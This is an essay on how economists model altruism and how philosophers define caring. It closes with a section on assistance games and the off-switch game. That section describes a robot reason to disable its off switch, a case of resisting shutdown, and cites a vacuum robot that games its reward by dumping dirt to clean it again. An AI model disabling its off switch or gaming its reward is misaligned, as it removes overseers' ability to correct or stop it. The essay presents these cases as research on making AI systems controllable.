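In a larger group, even modest weights can be too high. Suppose each of five friends values their own payoff at 1 and gives a weight of 0.2 to the utility of each of the other four. Each friend's utility u then satisfies u = 1 + 0.8u, so u = 5. If the weights rise to 0.3, the equation becomes u = 1 + 1.2u and u = −5, which is negative even though every payoff is positive. Checking the friends in pairs would not reveal this problem, because the product of the weights between any two of them is only 0.09.

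Ten people also have 90 weights on one another, which is a lot to ask them about. For groups such as volunteers choosing their next activity, Simon and colleagues suggest treating the group as an additional person, whose success depends partly on how well its members are doing. Each member cares only about their own outcome and the group's success. Ten members then need only 20 weights, ten on the group's success and ten for the group's dependence on them. The repeated effects of members and group on each other die out if each member's weight on the group, multiplied by the group's weight on that member, gives products that add up to less than 1. However, members can't have favourites. They must all rank outcomes for other members as the group does, so the model does not suit a volunteer who cares most about her sister.

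### Caring about later generations

Bergstrom extended his condition to infinitely many people, which allows for families that continue indefinitely. In *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, Galperti and Strulovici (2017) start with the present generation's preferences over what it and all its descendants consume. They call altruism pure if the present generation cares about its descendants' total utility, which includes the descendants' own concern for later generations. They call it direct if the present generation cares about every later generation for that generation's own sake, and not only about its children.

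Two main axioms describe these altruistic preferences between generations. Under the first, intergenerational separability, how much a grandmother values her granddaughter's wellbeing does not depend on how well off her other descendants are. To illustrate the second, altruism stationarity, suppose two plans give the grandmother the same consumption and her son finds them equally good, but she prefers the first for the sake of the generations after him. She should still prefer it if her son were not there and each later generation were one step closer to her.

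Together with some technical conditions, these axioms imply that the grandmother's utility has the form

U₀ = u(c₀) + αG(U₁) + α²G(U₂) + α³G(U₃) + …

Here c₀ is her consumption, U₁ is her son's total utility, U₂ is her granddaughter's, and so on. α is between 0 and 1, so more distant generations count for less. G converts a descendant's utility into what it is worth to her. Galperti and Strulovici show that G's slope can't exceed (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.5, the factors 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 1, and G's slope is at most 1. Her total weight on her descendants' utility is therefore at most 1, much as in Bergstrom's condition.

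Suppose G is a straight line with a slope of 0.6. The grandmother gives her son's utility a weight of 0.3 and her granddaughter's a weight of 0.15. Her son also gives his daughter's utility a weight of 0.3. The grandmother therefore cares about her granddaughter's consumption both directly and through her son, with a total weight of 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24, compared with 0.3 for her son's consumption.

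The son can give up 1 unit of utility from his own consumption to give his daughter 2. The transfer is worth −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4 to him, so he refuses. It is worth −0.3 + 0.24 × 2 = 0.18 to the grandmother, so she wants him to make it. She would refuse too in his place. Economists call this pattern present bias, because each generation is more reluctant to pass something on itself than to have a later generation do so. If the grandmother cared about her granddaughter only through her son's utility, she would always agree with him about such transfers.

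If G is a straight line, this formula matches the one Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968 for imperfectly altruistic generations. They treated steady discounting, in which each generation's consumption counts for a fixed fraction of the previous one's, as perfect altruism. In Galperti and Strulovici's theory, steady discounting instead comes from people who care directly only about their own children. A straight-line G requires a further axiom. If G flattens out as utility rises, making one generation richer reduces the weight on what later generations consume.

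They also conclude that such changes of view are weaker grounds for paternalistic intervention than economists often suppose, because the changes follow from caring about all one's descendants and need not be irrational. The argument relies on the grandmother assuming that her descendants will have preferences like hers. She may be wrong, particularly about those born long after her death.

### When mutual concern leads to efficient outcomes

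The grandmother and her son disagree about a transfer, which changes how much someone else can consume. Ray and Vohra study cases in which nobody can change what others consume. In their "games of love and hate", each person's payoff depends only on their own action and on everyone else's payoffs. Ben may be happier because Ann is happier, but her actions don't affect him in any other way.

The paper proves that every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own action. An equilibrium is Pareto optimal if no other set of actions would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The proof also requires that each set of actions leads to one consistent set of payoffs, that the feedback between people's payoffs doesn't grow without limit, and that payoffs don't jump when other people's payoffs change slightly. The first two requirements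 must also hold within any smaller group when the remaining people's payoffs are fixed.

The linear formulas show why this works for two people who are fond of each other. Ann controls only v_A and Ben only v_B. Both utilities rise with both values, so each does best by making their own value as high as possible, and once they have, neither utility can go higher. Ray and Vohra show that whenever everyone's concern for others is positive, a single combination of payoffs is best for all of them, and every equilibrium reaches it.

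Their general argument does not assume linearity. Suppose Ann and Ben are at an equilibrium with utilities of 5 each, and some other pair of actions would give them 7 each. Ray and Vohra first prove that a change of action benefits someone only if it would still do so with everyone else's utility held fixed. So if Ann and Ben both switched to the new actions while each still believed the other was at 5, neither would get more than 5. If they are fond of each other, a drop in either's utility would also lower the other's, and both would settle at 5 or below. The new actions would then have two consistent sets of payoffs, one at 7 and one no higher than 5, which the requirements rule out. With more people and mixed feelings, the proof fixes some people's payoffs and reduces the game to one player.

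The theorem also covers people who dislike each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each give the other's utility a weight of −0.5. Ann would like Ben to do badly, but she can influence him only through her own utility. The theorem no longer holds when the dislike is too strong. In an example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy whiskey but give the other's utility a weight of −2. When their two utility equations are solved together, a full measure of whiskey lowers the drinker's utility by a third and raises his enemy's by two thirds. Both therefore abstain and get 0, although each would get a third if both drank a full measure.

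Heifetz and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth utility functions, and in the linear two-person case it requires only that ab is below 1. In their model, people don't need to know who cares about whom. They take one another's wellbeing as given when they choose, and are in equilibrium if they have judged it correctly.

The restrictions exclude many games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In that game, one player's action directly changes what the other gets. Ray and Vohra show that one can rewrite such a game so that payoffs depend only on other payoffs, but the rewritten version breaks at least one of their requirements. They don't claim that games of love and hate are common.

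The theorem does not cover gifts either. Suppose Ann and Ben each give Carl's payoff a weight of 0.4 and care nothing for each other. Each can give up 1 so that Carl gains 2. This changes the giver's utility by −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so neither gives. If both gave, Carl would gain 4 and each giver would be better off by −1 + 1.6 = 0.6. Heifetz and colleagues note that Kenneth Arrow found that gift-giving among more than two people is inefficient in general, even when their feelings are purely loving. They attribute this to the direct effect of one person's gift on the welfare of others.

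### Dividing one plate of spaghetti

The theorem also doesn't apply when people share a fixed amount of something, because whatever one person takes, the other can't have. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (Bergstrom, 1989) presents a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love each other and also love spaghetti. Ray and Vohra cite it as a case in which people who all love one another can still face the usual trade-off between one person's utility and another's.

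Suppose Ann and Ben divide a plate of food. Each one's utility is the logarithm of their own share, and each gives the other's utility half the weight of their own. Each then wants two thirds of the food. If Ann has nine tenths, both would like her to have less. But when her share is between a third and two thirds, any change that pleases one of them displeases the other. This range narrows as the weights rise, much as Edgeworth expected for his bargainers, and as the weights approach 1, both want a nearly even split.

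Two agents who love each other can still rank experiences differently, even when they share them. Suppose an Italian dinner is worth 4 to Ann and 2 to Ben, and an Indian dinner is worth 2 to Ann and 4 to Ben. If each gives the other's total utility a weight of one half, Ann gets 6.67 from the Italian dinner and 5.33 from the Indian one, and Ben gets the reverse. Simon and colleagues show that in their version of the model, two altruists have identical utilities only if they value their own outcomes identically.

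People who love each other may also argue because each insists that the other take the better share. Suppose a large portion is worth 10 to whoever eats it and a small one is worth 6. If Ann's utility is her own payoff from eating plus twice Ben's, she gets 6 + 2 × 10 = 26 from letting him have the large portion and 10 + 2 × 6 = 22 from taking it. If Ben weights her payoff the same way, each will insist that the other take the large portion.

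Ann and Ben can't each want the other to have the large portion if they care about each other's utility and the feedback between their utilities dies out, which requires ab to be less than 1. Here a is the weight Ann gives Ben's utility, and b is the weight he gives hers. Ann wants Ben to have the large portion if a times his gain is greater than her loss, and Ben wants Ann to have it if b times her gain is greater than his loss. Each person's gain from getting the large portion equals their loss from giving it up, so both conditions can hold only if ab is greater than 1, where the signs in the solved formula reverse.

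With weights of a half, Ann and Ben quarrel only if they have another motive, such as the warm glow of giving. Ann must count Ben's glow as well as her own, since it is part of his utility. They both insist on giving away the large portion only if the glow is worth more than 4, the difference between the portions. Giving the large portion away is then worth more to each of them than eating it, so they are competing for the better role, as in any ordinary competition.

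## Is caring about someone more than preferring that they do well?

In the models so far, Ann cares about Ben if her utility function gives some weight to his payoff or his utility. The best-known objection to describing people this way comes from Sen (1977), who complained in *Rational Fools* that his fellow economists used a single ranking of outcomes to describe a person's choices, measure her welfare and sum up what she thinks ought to happen. He wrote that someone who had only one ranking for all these purposes "must be a bit of a fool".

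### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment, two motives that the single ranking does not distinguish. If hearing about torture makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes Sen's line that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

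Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large apple. A protests that this is unfair. B asks which one A would have taken, and A says the small one. B then can't see why A is complaining, since A has the small one. Sen answers that A would probably have taken the small apple out of commitment, for instance to good manners. If sympathy had been his motive, A would have lost nothing when B took the large one.

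Suppose the apples are worth 10 and 6 to whoever eats them. A is better off with the small apple only if he gives B's enjoyment more weight than his own, and in that case B did him a favour by taking the large one. A's anger makes more sense if he gives B's enjoyment no weight, because taking the small apple would then have been a sacrifice of 4 that he was willing to make and B was not.

The story is less clear than Sen suggests. A may have said "you choose" in the hope that B would be polite and leave him the large apple. Peacock (2011), in *Sen's Apples*, uses the example to explain one type of commitment, following a social norm, and also discusses the economist Geoffrey Brennan's doubts that it shows commitment at all. If the norm is that whoever chooses should leave the better apple, A can consistently be willing to choose the small apple himself but resent being left with it when B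 chooses. He eats the small apple in both cases, so a utility function can represent him only if it depends on who chose as well as on who eats which apple. Sen gave a similar example in 1997, of a guest at a garden party who would love to have the most comfortable chair if the host put her in it, but who won't rush to take it herself.

### Is it egoistic to help from sympathy?

Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because someone who takes pleasure in other people's pleasure may serve her own utility by helping them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that not all sympathy can be egoistic in this way, because some of it involves no action. If Ann is happier after hearing that Ben has recovered from an illness, she has done nothing, so she has no motive that could be egoistic. Sen's description applies only when Ann makes Ben better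 off, becomes better off as a result, and would not have acted without the prospect of her own gain.

Suppose helping Ben lowers Ann's welfare by 2 and his recovery would raise it by 5. If she thinks her help has a 60 per cent chance of working, she expects to gain 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1, so sympathy alone is enough to make her help. If she thinks the chance is 30 per cent, she expects to lose 0.5 and doesn't help. If she acted from commitment, she might help in both cases, because she wouldn't be doing it for her own gain.

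But commitment doesn't have to make her worse off. Sen's test is whether she would have made the same choice if she had expected another option to be better for her own welfare. As Peacock shows, a committed person may expect any result for herself, from the best available to the worst. A woman who pulls a child out of a river and enjoys the fame afterwards acted from commitment if she would have jumped in anyway.

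Peacock needs this emphasis on reasons because Sen's initial definition of commitment, choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than another, also covers some cases of sympathy. Suppose Ann expects 5 units of welfare from going to the cinema and 3 from visiting Ben, whose pleasure cheers her up. If she visits him for the sake of those 3 units, she acts for her own benefit, yet her choice meets the definition. Skipping the film is odd for someone pursuing her own welfare, but on Peacock's reading Sen's egoists need only seek to be better off, not to maximise their welfare.

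An older reason for doubting that sympathy is egoistic comes from Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who argued in 1726 that we enjoy getting something only because we already wanted it. Ben's recovery pleases Ann because she wanted him to recover, so her pleasure can't be what made her want it. Peacock quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Philip Pettit, that when another person's welfare matters to us as our own does, "let them fare well and we feel good".

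An imaginary pill can separate wanting the pleasure from wanting Ben to recover. Ann gives up 1 to take it, and it makes her believe that Ben has recovered when he hasn't, which gives her the same 5 of pleasure. To help him she gives up 2, and this time helping is sure to work. If she wants the pleasure, the pill is better because it leaves her 4 ahead instead of 3, but if she wants Ben to recover, it is useless. On Peacock's reading of Sen, her happiness after taking the pill wouldn't even count as sympathy, because it depends on a false belief about Ben and not on how he is.

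Commitment can fall short of caring in a different way. In a 1976 example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, you are bored and lonely in hospital when a friend visits. You thank him warmly, but he says he came out of duty and insists that he means it. The visit then loses much of its value. Your friend passes Sen's test, since he would have come whether or not he enjoyed it, but you had hoped he came for you. Many commitments are to a class, a community or a principle, and involve no particular person.

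Sen recognised a form of altruism in which the other person's wellbeing "remains a separate concern" and is not merely part of one's own utility. Peacock classes it with commitment. He adds that it still may not be concern for the other person as an end, because someone might help the other person only to obey God.

### Can a preference include commitment?

*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) describes two replies from philosophers who agree with Sen that commitment is important but think rational choice theory can accommodate it. Daniel Hausman proposes that economists use "preference" for a person's ranking of her options after she has taken everything into account. Ann's promises, principles and fondness for Ben then help form her preferences. If she keeps a promise to visit him although she would enjoy the cinema more, she prefers the visit in this sense,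 and a utility function can represent her choice.

Pettit replies by distinguishing two senses of desire. Roughly, a desire can be a felt pull towards something, or any state that moves a person to act on what she believes. Ann may feel no pull towards the hospital and still desire, in the second sense, to go.

Sen's later claim is harder to describe as a preference. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) acknowledges that Becker and others have broadened the content of self-interest, but he thinks people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, however unselfish. In his example, you have the window seat on a plane and your neighbour asks you to pull down the shade so that he can play a computer game. You like the sunshine and think the game is a waste of time, but you pull down the shade. Sen takes this to show that you can help your neighbour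 pursue his goal without adopting it as your own. Pettit objects strongly to the idea that people act on goals that are not theirs, and one could reply to Sen that your goal was to be considerate. Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen by arguing that members of a group can share a goal that none of them need hold individually.

Some economists think they don't need to answer Sen's question about motives. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 for what they called mindless economics, in which a utility function summarises choices, so evidence about people's minds can neither support nor refute it. On this view, an economist who writes Ann's utility as own + 0.5 × Ben's isn't claiming that Ann loves Ben, and the formula is a good one if it predicts what Ann does.

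This position is consistent and protects the formulas from most of Sen's criticism, but it also prevents economists from using them to measure welfare. Suppose Ann gives up 4 so that Ben can have 10, as the formula predicts. If she acts from sympathy, her welfare changes by −4 + 5 = 1, and they gain 11 together. If she acts from a commitment that gives her no satisfaction, she loses 4 and their combined gain is only 6. To know how much good the gift did, an economist has to know her motive. Sen concluded that evidence about commitment must come from introspection and discussion as well as from observed choices.

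Hausman's proposal similarly implies that caring about someone is more than preferring that they do well. If Ann's preference is the result of everything that matters to her, her care for Ben is one of its causes. Love, duty and fear of gossip could each produce the same preference.

### Kitcher's definition of altruism

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher defines psychological altruism by what a person wants and why she wants it. Suppose Ann has a sandwich that she would eat if she were alone, and Ben is hungry. Kitcher compares this situation with its solitary counterpart, an otherwise similar situation in which Ann's action makes no difference to Ben. He sets four conditions for altruism. Ann must act on a different desire from the one she would have had in the solitary case. Her new desire, perhaps to share the sandwich, must fit better with what she thinks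 Ben wants, and she must have it because she noticed what he wants. It must not come from an expectation that sharing will get her something she would have wanted anyway.

The selfish child in Becker's family meets every condition except the last. He does his mother a favour because he sees what she wants, but he does it for the money she will give him.

Ann's desires in the solitary case resemble the core preferences in Dziewulski and Woźny's theory, but Kitcher adds conditions about what causes the new desire. These conditions exclude people who only appear altruistic, but they make his definition harder to apply because an observer has to find out why Ann shared. Kitcher also says altruists differ in several ways besides the strength of their concern, including whom it covers, in which situations they feel it and how accurately they perceive what others want.

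In *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, Clavien and Chapuisat (2016) conclude that human beings can be psychologically altruistic, though some people suspect that evolution makes this impossible. They argue that the trait evolved because people generally directed it at those who improved the altruist's own chances of surviving and leaving descendants, such as children, romantic partners and friends who returned favours. This explains why the trait spread, but it doesn't imply that a mother who gets up in the night for her child is thinking about her descendants.

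Kitcher's definition covers single actions, so Ann could share her sandwich with Ben, meet all four conditions and never think of him again. It also measures her altruism by what she thinks Ben wants, even if he wants something that will hurt him. Philosophers who write about caring have tried to describe a relation that lasts longer and defers less to what the other person wants.

### Four accounts of caring

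In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall proposes that something is good for a person if one should want it for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares for her. This reverses the order that seems natural, which is to work out first what makes a life go well and then define caring about someone as wanting her life to go well. A woman who despises herself can see that a rest would be good for her and have no wish to take one, because she doesn't think she is worth the trouble. On Darwall's account, she understands her own welfare because she knows what someone who cared for her would want, even though she doesn't care for herself.

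Darwall's definition is circular if caring just means wanting someone's welfare. He replies that care is an attitude people can have, and recognise in others, before they have any theory of welfare. A plausible example is the alarm that the Confucian philosopher Mengzi thought anyone would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well. A harder problem is that we want some things for people we care about, such as a kind obituary, that arguably do them no good.

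Harry Frankfurt was more interested in how caring affects the carer. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he described a person who cares about something as identifying with it, so that she is vulnerable to its losses and benefits from its successes. Caring also has to be sustained, whereas a desire can come and go in a minute. Someone who cares about her garden wants to keep wanting it to flourish, and will try to revive her interest if she notices it fading. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt added that love is a disinterested concern for a particular individual. Someone moved by charity may not mind which poor family she helps, but a man who loves his daughter can't accept another child as an equivalent or simply decide to stop loving her.

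Nel Noddings, a founder of care ethics, holds that caring happens between two people and begins with attention. In *Caring* (1984), she describes "engrossment", in which the carer takes in how things are for the other person without first deciding what to look for, and "motivational displacement", in which the carer's energy goes to the other's needs and projects instead of her own. The relation is complete only when the other person receives the care, as when a baby settles or a student gets on with the work. An anonymous donation might do a lot of good without being caring in this sense.

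In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023), the psychologist Alison Gopnik objects more directly to the economists' formula. She argues that caring is not "simply a matter of adding the goals of another to your own utilities". Carers recognise that the other person's goals differ from their own and may conflict with them, but still help that person get what she needs to achieve her goals. The relationship is also unequal. A parent has abilities and resources that the child lacks, and must take responsibility for the child while helping her become able to decide for herself. A therapist may even help a patient form new desires. Bargaining between equals, who each try to get what they already want, doesn't involve helping the other party develop in these ways.

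Gopnik also thinks that care often comes before love. Animals that look after others' young show the same physiological changes as biological mothers, and human fathers and grandparents show similar changes when they actively care for babies. These changes seem to influence whether the carers continue to provide care. If she is right, the weight someone places on another's welfare results partly from looking after them, whereas modellers usually take that weight as given and use it to predict care.

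### Five marks of caring

None of these writers gives a complete list of what caring involves, and they disagree about what matters most. But the following five features can be drawn from their accounts:

1. Caring is for the other's own sake.
2. It aims at their good, and not only at what they say they want.
3. It attaches to this individual, whom nobody else can replace.
4. It holds when it costs the carer something.
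5. It shows in attention and feeling as well as in choice.

Gopnik's examples of paid carers have most of these features. Nursing home workers early in the Covid-19 pandemic said they kept going because they couldn't abandon a particular resident. A nurse Gopnik knows shops for her patients and sets rat traps in their rooms, although no insurer pays for it. Her wage doesn't explain why she sets the traps, and she had to notice the rats before she could do anything about them.

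Each of the five has its critics. Psychological egoists deny that anyone acts for another's own sake, and claim that every kindness is motivated by a wish to feel good or to avoid feeling bad. Butler's argument removes one reason for believing this, but it doesn't prove that people are ever unselfish, and psychologists have run experiments to test whether they are. An account of caring must also allow for mixed motives. A mother who hopes that her son will visit her in old age can still care about him for his own sake, as long as she would not abandon him if she learned that he was moving abroad.

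The claim that care aims at someone's good is controversial among people who think a person's good consists in getting what she wants. The economist John Harsanyi held that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for her. But he excluded preferences that rest on factual mistakes or careless thinking, so even he would not have Ann hand Ben a glass of petrol that he believes is gin. Other critics accept the difference between wants and welfare but worry about who will act on it. The nephew who sold his aunt's house, for example, was aiming at her good. Darwall deals with this by separating care from respect. Ann's care gives her a reason to want Ben to stop smoking, and her respect for him gives her a reason to leave the decision to him. Treating someone well therefore takes respect as well as care.

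Impartialists have the strongest objection to caring about irreplaceable individuals. William Godwin argued in 1793 that one should save a great archbishop from a burning building rather than his chambermaid, even if the chambermaid were one's own mother. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it makes no moral difference whether a child one can help is a neighbour's or lives thousands of miles away. Noddings drew the opposite conclusion from her account, and denied that we have a duty to care for starving children abroad when we can't complete the relation without neglecting people already in our care. Gopnik considers devotion to particular people morally admirable, but concedes that it can turn into indifference or hostility to everyone else.

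The impartialists' argument is mainly about how much each person should count. Whether one person can take another's place is a separate question. Gopnik mentions Buddhist meditation in which people call up what they feel for someone they love and gradually extend it to strangers and even enemies. Someone who succeeded would care about everybody equally, and could still mourn each of them as the person they were. So an impartialist can accept that caring attaches to individuals. Godwin and Singer reject the further claim that those we happen to be attached to deserve more of our help.

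Feminists have raised most of the objections to the requirement that care should persist when it demands sacrifice. Claudia Card warned in 1990 that an ethics built on caring might lead us to praise relationships so bad that people ought to leave them. Carol Gilligan, whose work on moral development inspired much of care ethics, thought that mature care includes care for oneself. These are good reasons to deny that more sacrifice always means more care, but they don't refute the weaker requirement that concern should survive some sacrifice. If Ann loses interest in Ben as soon as he is inconvenient, we doubt that she cared about him, although she may have enjoyed his company. A person can also care without ever having made a sacrifice, if she would have made one when needed.

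Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, doubt that caring requires any feeling beyond its effects. They can accept that caring involves attention, because attention changes what a person notices, remembers and does. If Ann is quick to see that Ben is unwell, can't concentrate while he is in surgery and makes plans for his recovery, a functionalist thinks no further fact about her inner feelings could decide whether she cares. By this standard, anything organised in the same way would also care, whatever it was made of. Opponents reply that something could show all these effects and still not mind what happened to Ben.

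Others think feeling is real but not essential to care. Kant described a man whose own grief has extinguished all his sympathy but who still helps people in distress from duty, and found moral worth in exactly this case. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), argues that sharing people's pain is a poor guide to helping them, although he favours a cooler compassion. Stocker's hospital patient would find something missing in Kant's man. But anyone who thinks care requires strong feeling must also explain the exhausted parent who feels nothing at four in the morning and still gets up. That parent's care shows more in months of habit than in any one night's emotion.

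### What altruistic utility functions can represent

In the simplest formula, Ann's utility is own + 0.5 × Ben's welfare. This formula captures acting for Ben's own sake better than Sen's criticism of sympathy suggests. The pill that makes Ann believe in Ben's recovery costs her 1 and does nothing for him, so its value under this formula is −1 and she refuses it. If she were after the pleasure of believing he is well, her formula would be own + 0.5 × what she believes Ben's welfare to be, which gives the pill a value of 4. But the simplest formula fits a woman who helps Ben because God commands it equally well, since she would refuse the pill too. The formula for a pure warm-glow giver doesn't capture acting for Ben's sake at all, because it leaves out his welfare.

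The formula can use what is good for Ben instead of what he wants, as long as someone supplies the numbers. Economists usually take them from money or from Ben's own choices, because these are easier to observe. If Darwall is right, a person's welfare is what someone who cared about them should want for them. Defining caring as a positive weight on another's welfare would then be circular, because we would need to know what caring is to find out what Ben's welfare is.

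Separate weights for separate people can represent favouritism. Suppose Ann's utility is

own + 0.5 × Ben's welfare + 0.05 × Carl's welfare

Ann will help Ben before Carl unless Carl would gain more than ten times as much. But if Ben loses 10 and Carl gains 100, her utility changes by −5 + 5 = 0. Many people who care about someone would accept such an exchange if the gain were a saved life and the loss a broken arm, but they would still be sorry about the arm. The sum represents Ann's choice correctly but leaves out the regret, because a single total does not show a loss that remains after a gain elsewhere has outweighed it.

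How well concern holds up under cost depends on the formula. With a fixed weight of 0.5, Ann gives up anything worth less to her than half of Ben's gain, whether she is rich or poor. Clavien and Chapuisat describe another function, which multiplies the two people's payoffs:

own × (Ben's)^a

Taking logarithms turns this into ln(own) + a ln(Ben's), so it ranks outcomes the same way as the logarithmic formula for Ann's gifts. With a = 0.5 and Ben holding 2 units, Ann will give up 1 of her 10 units if Ben gains about half a unit or more. If she has only 2 units, Ben must gain at least 6. This may be realistic for most people, as Clavien and Chapuisat suggest, but it makes Ann's concern weakest when helping hurts her most. Modelling the father who skips lunch for his daughter therefore requires a much larger weight.

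In a formula by the economist David Levine, the weight depends on the other person's kindness. If a is Ann's own altruism, b is Ben's, and λ is how strongly she responds to his, then her weight on his payoff is

(a + λb) / (1 + λ)

With a and λ both at 0.5, her weight is 0.5 if Ben is as altruistic as she is, a third if he is selfish, and a sixth if he is spiteful, with b at −0.5. This describes neighbours and colleagues reasonably well, but it is a strange way to describe looking after a newborn baby, who has no concern for anyone yet, or a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who can no longer show any. Gopnik regards such unequal relationships as the most vivid examples of care. Evolution may nonetheless favour some conditions on whom people help. Clavien and Chapuisat report a 2013 mathematical result by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in which selfishness and the ordinary altruistic weights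 are both less stable than a preference for the common welfare that people express only among others who share it.

Each of these functions describes Ann at a single time. Her weight on Ben could be 0.5 this month and 0.1 the next, and an economist could fit both months. If Ann cared about Ben in Frankfurt's sense, she would notice the change and try to reverse it. To represent this, the model would need something like Sen's ranking of rankings, in which Ann prefers having a ranking that favours Ben to having one that doesn't.

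The formula can account for some attention. Suppose Ben needs one of two medicines, and Ann has no idea which. The right one is worth 10 to him and the wrong one nothing. If she guesses, he gains 5 on average, and if she asks him first, he gains 10. If she gives his gains a weight of 0.5, the extra 5 is worth 2.5 to her, so she will ask if doing so lowers her own utility by less than that. Economists can use this to explain why people find out more about those who matter to them. However, Ann must already know that there is a decision to make. Noddings's carer is attending to Ben before that, and so notices that he is ill.

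## What does an assistance game optimise, and does the assistant care?

Ann weighs Ben's welfare against her own interests, and the formulas for her choices mostly assume that she knows what helps him. In an assistance game, the machine has no interests apart from the human's, and it starts without knowing what those are.

### Wanting coffee for someone else

Suppose a household robot watches its owner, Dana, make coffee every morning. Engineers can program it to infer a reward function that would explain her behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, recounts how Stanford researchers used it to teach a model helicopter aerobatic stunts. The software inferred from pilots' demonstrations what they were trying to do, adopted that aim and learned to achieve it.

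This works for stunts, but if the robot adopts Dana's reward function in the same way, it will try to get coffee for itself. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), "We don't want the robot to want coffee!" They instead gave the robot a fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and left it to learn her reward function. Christian compares this kind of help to the way eighteen-month-old children will often pick up something an adult is reaching for and hand it over.

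Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that Dana behaves as if nobody were watching, and this fault is harder to fix. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modelled the human and the robot as two players in one game.

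### The game and one round of it

Their game, which most researchers now call an assistance game, has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- Θ, the possible values of θ, the parameters that describe what the human wants
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
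- P₀, the probabilities of the starting states and of the values of θ, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1

At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state and act, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

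where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The robot can't base its actions on θ, so it keeps a belief, b(θ), about how likely each value is. After each human action it multiplies b(θ) by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted as she did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To do this, it needs a model of how people choose.

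Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief about θ, and θ itself, which the human knows. The robot therefore doesn't need to store the history that led to its belief. This makes the game far easier to solve than most games in which players have private information, although large versions are still very hard.

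In their example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human, Dana, and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Dana acts first and can make two items. The robot can then make 50 of each, or 90 of one kind. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose the robot expects Dana to make two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. She makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is between 0 and a third, with an average of a sixth. It then makes ninety staples, because their expected value is 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for ninety paperclips.

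Dana can do better by choosing her items partly to inform the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, and the robot would then make ninety more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth another 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Dana's teaching and the robot's learning both increase the reward they share, so neither needs a separate instruction to do its part.

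### Where the idea came from and Russell's case for it

In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues had already proposed a model in which a digital assistant must work out a user's hidden goal. They treated the user as part of the assistant's environment, so she had no reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled her as a second player in the game, which gave her a reason to do so.

One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has since become the best-known advocate of assistance games. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. People rarely manage to write down their objectives completely and correctly. In an example from a textbook Russell co-wrote, a vacuum-cleaning robot gets a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so it repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up. A more capable machine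 will pursue a wrong objective more effectively and so do more damage.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell replaces the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell says in a set of lecture slides that in the best solutions to such an assistance game, the machine defers to people, asks permission and allows them to switch it off, and that a better AI then leads to better outcomes. Researchers have studied the claim about the off switch in the most detail.

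### The off-switch game

Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so a robot whose only objective is to deliver coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it places no value on its own existence. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

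Suppose the robot is about to tidy Dana's desk. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this is worth +10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20 because her papers are in an order she needs. If she always judges correctly, its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to her: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

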